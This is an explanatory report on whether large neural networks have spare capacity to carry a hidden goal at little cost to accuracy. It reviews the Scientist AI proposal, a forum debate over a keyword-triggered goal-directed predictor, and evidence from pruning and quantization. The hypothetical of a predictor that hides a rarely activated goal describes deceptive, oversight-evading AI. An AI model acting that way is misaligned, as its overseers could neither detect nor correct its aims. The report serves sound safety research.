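# Spare capacity in large neural networks and the cost of carrying extra functions

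## The disputed claim and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which training sets from data. Engineers who delete many of these numbers from a trained network often find that it works almost as well as before. Such a network seems to have spare capacity, meaning capacity that another function could use with little or no loss of accuracy at the task the network was trained for.

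The amount of spare capacity matters to a proposal in AI safety. Some researchers want to build a very capable predictor, a network trained only to assign probabilities to data, with no reward for the effects of its outputs. Such a network might still develop a goal that it rarely acts on. Training for accuracy should work against the goal if carrying it makes the network much less accurate, but offers little protection if it barely reduces accuracy.

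### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers *h*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W* and applies a simple non-linear function *f* to produce the next list, *f*(*Wh*). The numbers in these lists are called activations, and each position in a list is often called a neuron. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training.

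The length of the list is the layer's width. A layer 10,000 numbers wide with a square matrix holds 100 million weights but only 10,000 activations at a time. "Capacity" can mean the number of weights, the number of activations, the bits a network stores, or the features it represents, and a network may have plenty of one but be short of another.

Log loss measures how well the network predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually occurred:

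L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token *t* | earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A token adds 0.69 nats to the sum if the network gave it a probability of one half, and 3.0 nats if the probability was one in twenty.

Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. On each batch of training text, it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: *w* becomes *w* − η ∂L/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. The size of the move is proportional to that response, so a weight that has no effect on the loss does not move.

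### The claim that hidden agendas pay twice

The disputed claim comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a neural network called the inference machine, which answers questions by approximating what those theories imply. The ideal target is the Bayesian posterior, in which a theory's probability is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data. They credit the researcher Paul Christiano with the worry that some theories might both explain the data and encode hidden goals.

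They give two reasons to think this difficult. The first is that a theory's prior falls exponentially with the length of its description. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut the prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and elaborate agentic behaviour would probably need many more. The second concerns likelihood. Exact inference takes too much computation, so a network has to approximate it, and that network never has enough size, training time or run-time computation. Any additional inference task, such as working out a long-term plan for taking over, would therefore make its predictions less precise somewhere else.

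An earlier part of the same paper describes the mechanism. The inference machine estimates how well each theory fits the data, and when its compute is limited, it tends to underestimate the fit of theories that are computationally demanding to reason with. The equations of quantum physics cover large molecules in principle, but a machine with limited compute predicts those molecules better using the cruder rules of chemistry, so it comes to rate chemistry higher. A theory that requires inference the data do not call for would be underrated in the same way.

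Bengio and colleagues write that "more research is needed to understand this threat model", and they report no measurement of either penalty.

The penalty on description length applies to theories, and the prior over theories does not directly count the bits of a goal lodged in the weights of the inference network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this distinction themselves in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They treat a malicious process hidden in the weights as a departure of the network from the posterior, and they use a separate argument to bound the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. For goals in the weights, then, only the shortage of compute carries over from the 2025 claim.

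That shortage is also more plausible for some networks than for others. The inference machine would train on synthetic examples, which its designers can generate without limit, so a larger network could always improve further. The 2025 paper contrasts this with ordinary networks that imitate a fixed body of data, where the amount of data ultimately limits accuracy. A very large ordinary network could therefore have spare capacity that training on its data would not use.

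### Neurons to spare

*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training has optimized every part of a language model for predicting the next token, so a separate underlying goal would be extra machinery with no benefit. A critic replied in the comments that a model could be strongly goal-directed and still predict almost as well. The critic imagined a model that gives a keyword a one-in-a-trillion chance at each token and stops predicting altogether once the keyword appears.

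The arithmetic supports the critic on output error, since reserving a probability of 10⁻¹² for a token that never occurs raises log loss by about 10⁻¹² nats per token. But the critic also supposed that the network constantly computes the hidden goal to check for an exceptionally good opportunity. That computation uses weights and activations whether or not the keyword ever appears, and the tiny output error doesn't measure what else they might have been used for.

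The critic then argued that once the goal very rarely disturbs the output, the only remaining pressure to remove it is that removal would free some neurons, and "a large neural net has a lot of spare neurons". A defender of the post asked whether anyone would really expect part of a network to be left blank, given that gradient descent adjusts every weight. The critic replied that they would if the lottery ticket hypothesis is true. A lottery ticket is a small subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting weights, performs as well as the full network. On the critic's reading, some parts of a network start out close to useful and improve, while training only stops the others from interfering. The critic also cited distillation, in which engineers train a large network and then condense it into a small one that outperforms a small network trained directly.

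Neither argument fully supports its conclusion. Lottery tickets and distillation are evidence that a smaller network could do the same job, but the large network's remaining weights may still be in use. Gradient descent does act on every weight, but only in proportion to how much changing that weight affects the loss, so it may put almost no pressure on a function that barely affects the loss.

The defender eventually conceded that an underlying goal might persist if it ever arose, but still denied that it would arise. The defender argued that gradient descent adds structure that improves results locally, and that any other structure has to arise by chance.

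### What a goal would have to add

To act on a goal only in some situations, a network needs four parts, which this report calls goal machinery: a representation of the goal, a condition for acting on it, a way to choose outputs that serve it, and a link from that choice to the output. How much of this machinery would have to arise by chance depends on what the network already contains.

A predictor of human text may already have much of this. People write to achieve aims, and predicting their text well means representing those aims. One commenter in the thread argued that a system able to name the best move in a chess position must do some search internally, and that predicting source code and mathematical proofs benefits from the same kind of reasoning between one token and the next. When the predictor models a person with a plan, the modelled choice also has to reach the output, because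 the network must predict the person's next word. The network could therefore already have a representation of goals, a method of choice and a route to the output because they help it predict.

The main new part is the condition for acting, a switch that turns this machinery on where the text does not call for it and lets the result override the ordinary prediction. A goal that no writer in the data pursues would also need its own representation, though perhaps one built from concepts already present. The critic thought the switch could be "a single extraneous activation", which might well appear by accident. The critic cited adversarial examples as a precedent. These are inputs that cause an otherwise accurate image classifier to make errors.

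The switch may be larger than that, because recognizing a good opportunity to change the world is much harder than detecting a keyword. The defender argued that such a goal constrains the weights enormously more than prediction does, since the network must judge what the input implies about the state of the world and how each possible token would change it. The network may already be able to make some of these judgements, because it has to predict people who make them, but the thread doesn't show how many.

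Another participant rejected this accounting altogether and argued that machinery capable of serious planning comes with its own goals. On this view, it has no clean "goal slot" where prediction can insert the aims of the person being modelled. It models that person much as an actor plays a character, without sharing the character's values. If so, the goal is not an addition, and removing it would damage prediction. The commenter drew an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures that want other things. The division into four parts assumes that goals and planning can be at least partly separated, and the commenter's position is a reason to treat that assumption as tentative.

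### Three costs, and what "nearly free" means

Whatever the addition consists of, it can cost the predictor in three ways.

The most obvious effect of an extra function is that it occupies parameters that prediction could otherwise use. The marginal loss cost is the rise in log loss when a small amount of capacity goes from prediction to something else. An extra function can also interfere with the network's features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in its activations. When two such directions overlap, activity in one causes errors in reading the other, and even a function built from very few weights could disturb many features. Further training also keeps changing the weights, so something must preserve a function that contributes nothing to prediction.

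The critic in the forum suggested that the same neurons might serve both prediction and the hidden goal. Sharing neurons saves parameters but makes interference more likely. It also helps the goal persist, because a small change that weakened the goal would weaken prediction too. As an extreme case, the critic described a network that runs an encrypted program, where any small adjustment turns the whole computation into nonsense. The critic granted that such a network is unlikely to form and offered it only to show that local adjustment cannot repair every structure.

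Calling an extra function "nearly free" can mean that its cost is too small to measure, too small for training to act on, or exactly zero.

Whether an increase in loss is measurable depends on the test. If the loss on single tokens varies with a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.002 nats. Comparing two networks on the same text reduces the noise considerably, but it stays far above the trillionth of a nat in the keyword example. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that raw loss figures also give a wrong sense of scale for the damage done when researchers replace some of a network's activations with approximate reconstructions. Bushnaq tentatively suggests estimating how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. By that measure, an increase that looks trivial in nats may equal a substantial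 part of a training run's compute.

What training can act on depends on the optimizer, especially the noise between batches and the number of steps. Over ten trillion tokens, the keyword's 10⁻¹² nats per token add up to 10 nats, or about 14 bits. An exact Bayesian learner would therefore penalize the hypothesis by a factor of roughly 22,000, more than the factor of 1,024 in Bengio and colleagues' example. But gradient descent processes one batch at a time, and in any batch a contribution that small is lost in the ordinary variation of the text.

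A cost of exactly zero is a stricter condition. The function must not change the loss on the training data, and the capacity it occupies must not be useful for prediction. The gradient of the loss then does nothing to remove the function, and only other influences can gradually weaken it, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

If the inference network is always short of compute, the claim of Bengio and colleagues implies that any goal that needs extra computation has some cost. The claim does not specify the size of that cost, and the critic's argument requires only that it be too small for training to act on, so both could be right about the same network. Failing to detect the cost in a test would not settle the dispute, because a training run uses trillions of tokens and may respond to differences that a test on a million tokens cannot resolve.

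## How much of a trained network can be removed

People believe that large networks have spare neurons mostly because of pruning experiments, in which engineers delete weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained network and measure how much worse it performs. In current open language models, the smallest tested deletion that raises the loss on mathematics problems by one nat ranges from 30% to 80% of the weights. These percentages measure how much of a network can be removed, which may be far more than the share it doesn't use.

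### Scoring, removing and repairing

Pruning starts by giving each weight a score that estimates how much the network depends on it. The engineer sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, either with a quick calculation or with further training. Some methods skip this adjustment.

The simplest score is the weight's absolute size, |*w*|. A more careful score estimates the rise in loss. For a small change δ to the weights,

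ΔL ≈ *g*·δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

where *g* is the gradient of the loss and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Training ends where the gradient is close to zero, so the first term drops out. Deleting a single weight *w* changes it by −*w*, and the estimate becomes

ΔL ≈ ½ *h* *w*²

where *h* is the curvature along that weight. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed this score in 1989 under the name Optimal Brain Damage.

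The two scores can rank weights differently. Suppose weight A is 0.1 with curvature 8, and weight B is 0.5 with curvature 0.08. Ranking by size deletes A, which raises the loss by ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04 nats. Deleting B raises it by only ½ × 0.08 × 0.5² = 0.01 nats, although B is five times larger.

Suppose also that the two weights partly do the same job, so that the mixed second derivative between them is 0.6. After deleting B, the engineer can raise A from 0.1 to 0.1375, which reduces the increase in loss from 0.01 nats to about 0.004. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.08 nats. This is well above the 0.05 nats obtained by adding the separate estimates, because each of those assumes the other weight is still there to do part of the shared job.

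Scores rank the weights but don't determine how many to delete. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule in *Effective Model Pruning*. They divide each score by the total, so that the shares ω add up to one, and keep the 1/Σω² highest-scoring weights. The rule keeps all four weights if their scores are equal, but only about one if a single score dominates. On four small image classifiers, it removed between 43% and 62% of the components and lowered the loss in all four cases, by at most 0.105.

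The number of weights the rule keeps is a poor measure of how much of a network is used, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the rule keeps 2/π of them, or 64%, whether or not the network has learned anything. Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the loss change, but it grows with the square of the summed absolute weights. For a billion weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, that factor is 10¹⁴, so the bound rules out very little in a language model.

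### Lottery tickets and rewinding

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced the lottery ticket experiments, which combined pruning with retraining. They saved a copy of a network's random starting weights, trained the network, and deleted a share of the weights, choosing the smallest. They then reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values, trained again, and repeated the cycle. Deleting 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 11% of the original weights after ten rounds.

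Frankle and Carbin found that small networks that classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs contained subnetworks 10–20% of the original size, and sometimes smaller, that matched the full network's accuracy. The same subnetworks did worse when training started from new random weights, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

The procedure failed on deeper networks. In 2019 Frankle and colleagues found that it worked on these networks if they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, between 0.1% and 7% of the way through. With this change, called rewinding, they removed 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and still matched the full network's accuracy.

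The rewinding results weaken the critic's view that lottery tickets start out close to useful. In the larger networks, no subnetwork could succeed alone from its random starting weights. The full network had to train for a while first, and the weights that pruning later removed took part in that early training.

### A theorem about very wide layers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, give a mathematical reason to expect redundancy in wide networks. The output of a simple two-layer network is a sum over its *d* neurons,

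*f*(*x*) = Σ *v*ᵢ σ(*w*ᵢ·*x*)

where *w*ᵢ holds the weights into neuron *i*, *v*ᵢ holds the weights out of it, and σ is a non-linear function. The order of the neurons makes no difference to the sum. Each neuron is therefore a point in a space of *m* dimensions, where *m* counts the numbers that describe it.

If many points lie in a bounded region, some must be close together. The compression method takes a crowded cluster, removes some of its neurons, and gives each of the rest a larger output weight. It chooses those weights to preserve the cluster's averages of products of up to *k* coordinates. For a cluster of diameter *r*, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to *r*ᵏ⁺¹. Repeating this reduces *d* neurons to on the order of (log(*d*/ε))ᵐ, with an error of at most ε, and in general no method can improve on that number by more than a constant factor.

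The result also covers training, because gradient descent applies the same update rule to every neuron in a layer, so the trained network's predictions do not depend on the order of the starting neurons either. An engineer can therefore compress the network before training, rescale each neuron's gradient suitably, and reach almost the same predictions. Wang and colleagues call this the dynamical lottery ticket hypothesis. In their test, a network with 10,000 neurons and its compressed version with 1,000 had nearly indistinguishable loss curves when learning a function of two variables.

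The proof requires that the weights stay within a fixed bound and that the trained predictions can be expanded as a power series in the starting weights. It covers one layer at a time, and the rate for deep networks is still an open question.

The dimension *m* is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to language models, whose neurons each have thousands of incoming and outgoing weights. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that language data have an effective dimension of about ten, which might lower *m*. Even then, with the constant factor set to one, (log *d*)¹⁰ falls below *d* only when the layer has more than about 10¹⁵ neurons. The theorem supports the idea that width creates redundancy, but it gives no estimate of the redundancy in any existing model.

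### Deleting weights from language models

Retraining a large language model after each round of pruning takes too much computation, so researchers turned to one-shot methods, which prune once without retraining. SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh published in 2023, works through the network piece by piece. It deletes weights, then solves a least-squares problem to adjust the remaining ones so that each piece's output on sample text changes as little as possible. Frantar and Alistarh used it to remove 50–60% of the weights from two models with about 175 billion parameters each, and performance fell only slightly. Both models were trained on little text for their size by current standards.

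Wanda, a simpler method from the same year, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the activation it receives. A large weight therefore gets a low score if its input is usually close to zero.

Results on current open models vary widely. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, pruned models from several families by weight size alone, with no repair afterwards. They measured the log loss on reference solutions to 64 problems each in mathematics, programming and question answering. The table gives the change in loss, in nats per token, for some of the models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo families. The last column gives the smallest tested deletion that raised the mathematics loss by at least one nat.

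| Model | Maths, 30% removed | Code, 30% removed | Questions, 30% removed | Maths, 50% removed | Deletion that costs 1 nat or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 | +1.31 | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.45 | +0.67 | 60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.83 | +1.47 | +0.24 | +7.00 | 40% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.68 | +0.46 | +0.54 | +17.10 | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 | +15.21 | 30% |
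| OLMo-3-7B | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.22 | 65% |
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 80% |

Removing 30% of OLMo-3-32B's weights raises its loss on mathematics by about 0.01 nats. Removing the same share of Gemma-3-27B's weights raises its loss by about 4 nats, so the typical probability of a correct token falls by a factor of more than 50. Size does not explain the difference, since Gemma-3-27B is far more fragile than Gemma-3-12B. Cheng and colleagues did not measure which features of the training data or method make a model family robust.

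The score used to choose which weights to delete matters almost as much as the model. With half the weights removed, Gemma-3-4B loses 7.00 nats on mathematics when pruned by size and 0.48 when pruned with Wanda. For Qwen3-4B the figures are 1.31 and 0.19. The comparison slightly favours Wanda because it leaves the matrices that encode tokens untouched and so deletes fewer weights in total. Still, Gemma-3-4B had the same capacity in both tests, so a large part of the 7-nat loss comes from a bad choice of weights to delete.

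### Deleting layers and neurons

The methods above delete weights scattered throughout the network. Deleting whole layers is much more disruptive. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, compare the activations that enter each layer, group layers with similar activations, and delete the most redundant ones from each group. They report results as perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, on C4, a collection of web text. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities gives the rise in nats per token:

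| Model | Layers removed | Rise in loss | Layers removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 0.50 | 9 of 32 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 0.64 | 9 of 36 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 0.95 | 13 of 40 | 1.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 1.07 | 13 of 40 | 2.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 1.41 | 9 of 32 | 2.67 |

All of these deletions raise the loss substantially, and removing two more layers roughly doubles the increase in several models. The choice of layers again makes a large difference. An older method also removed seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B, but raised the loss by 4.9 nats instead of 1.4. The network is not repaired after the deletion, so the later layers receive activations unlike any in training. Part of the rise comes from this mismatch and would shrink if the remaining layers could adapt.

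Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, measured how much adaptation can recover after pruning. They deleted neurons from Qwen2.5 models specialized for mathematics or programming, specifically from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately. They scored each neuron by comparing its average activation on the model's own task with its activation on general question answering and everyday dialogue, then removed the neurons least specific to the task.

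The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 94.5% of a set of school-level problems before pruning. It solved 92.2% with a tenth of these neurons removed, 85.7% with a fifth removed and 57.9% with 35% removed. Across the models, performance fell much faster once more than 15–20% of the neurons were removed. The pruned models also began to repeat themselves or fail to end their answers. With 30% of the neurons removed, the mathematics model did so on 99.7% of the problems, although it still solved 68.7% of them.

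Further training with low-rank adapters (small trained additions to frozen weight matrices) raised the most heavily pruned mathematics model's score from 57.9% to 73.8%. Pruning had lowered the corresponding programming model's score from 85.4% to 43.3%, and the same kind of training raised it to 68.3%. When Siam and colleagues instead deleted the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the task, performance collapsed completely. The percentage of neurons removed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were selected.

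### The pruning law and the point of collapse

Cheng and colleagues looked for a quantity that would explain the damage better than the share of weights removed. Their pruning law relates the loss on a capability to the "deleted capability mass" *m*, a measure of how much of what that capability depends on has gone:

ΔL = *g*·δ*w* + *C* *m*^η

The first term in the expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage is the gradient of the capability's loss times the change in the weights. It is not zero here, because the model did not train specifically on these test problems, and it can be negative. For Qwen3-4B with 30% of its weights removed, this term predicts that the question-answering loss will fall by 0.83 nats, and the measured fall was 0.79. However, a lower loss does not guarantee better answers. In four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B, the question-answering loss fell but the share of exactly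 correct answers did not rise.

In the second term, *C* and η are fitted constants. The exponent η ranges from 1.2 to 2.2 across the families. When the law uses the share of all weights removed instead of the capability mass, the exponents range from 3.2 to 8.7. The law fits the data well up to the point of collapse, but it forecasts poorly. When Cheng and colleagues fitted it on some families and tested it on another, the average error was 2.17 nats. This is smaller than the 10.3 nats for the version based on the share of weights, but larger than most of the losses at 30% in the table of models above. The law also requires measurements of the model after pruning, so it explains damage that has already happened.

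For prediction they use a simpler formula, in which the loss rises as a power of the share of weights removed. On the Pythia models, a set of small research models, the fitted exponent was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. The second-order estimate roughly explains exponents of this size. If the weights are spread evenly near zero, deleting the smallest share *s* removes all weights below a threshold proportional to *s*. The sum of their squares then grows as *s*³, and so does the estimated loss if curvature is equal everywhere and the weights act independently. This explanation is only partial, because Cheng and colleagues found exponents from 2.3 to 6 for these two capabilities when they fitted individual Pythia checkpoints.

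With an exponent near 3 or 4, the first deletions do very little damage. At 3.75, removing 10% of the weights does under 2% as much damage as removing 30%. The measurements on Gemma-3-4B are similar, at 0.02 nats for 10% and 0.83 for 30%. The test can barely detect damage this small, since the median change at 10% across the models was 0.013 nats, which Cheng and colleagues treat as the level of measurement noise.

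Beyond a certain point in pruning, the loss rises sharply and the second-order estimate is off by orders of magnitude. Cheng and colleagues studied this collapse in three models by identifying the coordinates that mattered most to one capability and not to the others, then tracking what share of them remained prominent as pruning went on. That share fell steadily from the first deletions, while the loss was still flat. The collapse came when the share reached about 4–10% in the Gemma models and 13–23% in Qwen. They call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, the network is already losing something it used while the loss is flat, but still has enough left to perform well.

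### From removable to spare

The average loss can also stay flat while the network forgets information it rarely uses. Suppose a fact matters for one token in a million, and forgetting it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.000005 nats. Forgetting a thousand such facts would raise it by 0.005 nats, which is still below the noise level in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. They cite earlier studies in which compression did the most harm to performance on knowledge-intensive tasks and harder reasoning problems.

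More general changes in the output can also be hard to detect from the loss. If pruning shifts the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens, without systematically favouring or disfavouring the correct token, the loss rises by about half the variance of the shifts. A typical shift of 0.1 changes the relative probabilities of tokens by about 10% but raises the loss by only 0.005 nats.

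Pruning with some scores is especially likely to remove rarely used functions. To measure activations for Wanda, Cheng and colleagues used 128 documents, or about 65,000 tokens in their tests on Pythia. A function that is active once in a million tokens would probably not appear in that sample, so weights that serve only that function would get low scores. The same would be true of a goal that becomes active only when a rare opportunity arises. Pruning might delete either one without visibly changing the loss, so an unchanged loss does not show that the deleted weights did nothing.

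Other weights may serve as backups. In the worked example, deleting either A or B did little damage partly because the other remained. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes similar backups in GPT-2 small, a small language model, where some attention heads (components that move information between token positions) take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it. Such a backup contributes little on ordinary text, but it makes the network more robust, and deleting it together with the main component would do much more damage than deleting either alone.

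Recovery after retraining is also ambiguous. Siam and colleagues retrained their pruned mathematics models on about 7,500 problems of the same type as the test problems. The remaining neurons may have held most of the ability already and needed only a small correction, or they may have relearned part of it. In the second case, the deleted neurons had contributed to the ability, and the remaining neurons learned to replace them. The neurons that the method removed first were those most active on dialogue and question answering relative to mathematics. A model that predicts general text would need many of these neurons, even though they were dispensable for solving mathematics problems.

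Pruning results give an upper estimate, at least on text like the test text, of how much the loss would rise if some of a network's weights were used for another function. Suppose that deleting a set of weights raises the loss by ΔL. A designer could put those weights back with new values that compute something else. If their results don't affect the prediction, the loss is still only ΔL higher, and training the other weights around the new function could lower it.

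For OLMo-3-32B, this means almost ten billion weights could go to another function while raising the loss by only 0.01–0.03 nats on the three tests. Even elaborate goal machinery might fit into that many weights. The estimated increase for Gemma-3-27B is about 4 nats, but a better score or some repair might have lowered it greatly, so it does not show that an extra function would raise that model's loss by much.

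The new function's results must stay out of the prediction, which is hard to achieve with scattered weights. A deleted weight adds nothing to the neuron it feeds, but a reused weight adds a signal that may interfere with prediction if prediction depends on that neuron. The upper estimate leaves out this interference. Using whole neurons or layers would keep the new function more separate, but removing them causes higher measured losses. Removing 30% of OLMo-3-7B's weights worsens its prediction of mathematics by 0.03 nats, while removing 7 of its 32 layers worsens its prediction of web text by 0.50 nats.

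The estimate also applies only to the network as it was trained. In *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, Dauphin and Bengio (2013) trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 to 15,000 neurons and counted errors on the training images. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons cut the benefit of each additional neuron by a factor of ten. Beyond 5,000, each new neuron removed less than one error, which is worse than if it had simply memorized one misclassified image. Dauphin and Bengio concluded that gradient descent was failing to use the added capacity. Such neurons can be deleted or given another function with little increase in loss. With longer or better training, though, they might have lowered the loss, and reassigning them would then raise it by more than pruning the original network had indicated.

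## Whether larger and longer-trained models have less to spare

Dauphin and Bengio's networks had spare neurons because training failed to use them. Today's largest models train on far more data with better methods, which may have put that spare capacity to use. If so, results from small or briefly trained networks overstate how much room large models have for an extra function. The evidence is mixed. In two model families, larger models compensate less for damage to one particular skill, but size has no consistent effect on how much damage a model tolerates before its average loss rises. However, even models with over a trillion parameters still seem to have too little room for rare facts.

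### How well models compensate for damage

When part of a network stops working, other parts can partly compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether larger models compensate as well as smaller ones do. They gave models sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They measured the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. An undamaged model typically has a gap of about 4.3, which makes the right name about 74 times as probable as the wrong one.

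Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the right name and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads do the opposite and lower the logit of a name that the network is already about to predict. Gupta and colleagues switched off retrieval heads and accounted for the result with an identity:

H = D − R − B − N

- *D*, the deficit, is the direct contribution to the gap that the damaged heads no longer make.
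- *H*, the harm, is the amount by which the gap actually shrinks.
- *R* is the release of suppression. With less of a signal to suppress, the copy-suppression heads subtract less.
- *B* is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward blocks.
- *N* is the effect of the final normalization, which rescales the activations just before the output.

The identity holds by definition, so it can't explain why a network repairs itself, but it shows where the repair comes from.

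They applied it to six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits because the most important heads contribute different amounts in each. The smallest model made up about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest made up only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of 0.38. Much of the difference comes from the copy-suppression heads, which normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest. The largest model can therefore recover much less by reducing that suppression.

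A second test used 2,000 new sentences and deficits of about 0.8 logits:

| Pythia model | Deficit (logits) | Harm (logits) | Harm as a share of the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage and the three larger ones repaired less than half. Most of the change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models had almost identical results, so this trend is a poor basis for extrapolating to models a hundred times larger. Gupta and colleagues also tested only one training run at each size, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between runs.

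Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, a milder form of damage, gave a similar result. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily in between. In OPT, an older family of models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. But deleting half of all the heads at random produced no steady trend with size.

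Weaker repair does not necessarily mean less spare capacity. Released suppression comes from heads that were already doing a job, so it is not evidence that the smaller models have unused parts. The larger models also still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their normal output, harm in the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. They selected 34 responding heads in that model and only one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

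The harm is also small in log loss. If the two names were the only possible continuations, shrinking the gap from 4.32 to 3.94 would raise the loss by about 0.006 nats on the affected tokens, which are a small fraction of ordinary text. The experiment covers one retrieval task, built from sentence templates, in models far smaller than frontier models. It also can't show the effect of longer training. All the Pythia models train on the same text, so the largest sees only about a thirtieth as many tokens per parameter as the smallest.

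### Data per parameter and the effect of rounding

Quantization is also a way to test whether heavily trained models have less spare capacity. It stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of allowed values. If the loss barely changes, the network did not depend on the weights' exact values.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, concluded that more training makes rounding more harmful. They trained 465 language models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. The extra loss from rounding the weights after training followed the formula

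δ = *C* · (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) · e^(−*P*/*c*)

where *D* is now the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits kept per weight. The constants *C*, *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the data. Since *a* and *b* turned out to be similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. At a fixed amount of data, larger models suffered less. Kumar and colleagues suggested that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so that disturbing them does more harm.

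If longer training leaves a model with less spare capacity, that would matter for current models. Training with a fixed compute budget works best at about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often use many more to get a small model that takes less compute to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, twice the highest ratio that Kumar and colleagues tested.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this explanation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They followed six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding rose early in training and then stayed roughly constant through about ten trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began to reduce the learning rate, the step size of gradient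 descent. By then the model had been trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and reduced the learning rate at different points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. The damage from rounding was similar in every case. Kumar and colleagues had lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly with data in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed stable in the 160-million-parameter one.

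The learning rate therefore explains at least much of the earlier trend. Large steps keep jolting the network's weights, so its performance can't depend on their exact values. As the steps shrink, the weights settle and the loss falls. A finished model may be sensitive to rounding because its weights settled more precisely, even if it stores no more information. But the new results measure sensitivity to rounding rather than the amount of information stored, so they don't show that heavily trained models have spare capacity either.

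Kumar and colleagues also rounded weights during training, and found that low precision acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

*N*_eff = *N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))

where γ is a fitted constant. Each additional bit adds less than the one before. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar saturating relation to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. The formula does not carry over to every number format, and *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations for the floating-point formats in common use. It too suggests that low precision does more harm as "knowledge intensity" increases.

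The last bits of a 16-bit weight thus contribute little to prediction, and in that sense they are spare. But they would be hard to use for an extra function, because the network multiplies activations by the whole weight, and changing the last bits has almost no effect on anything it computes.

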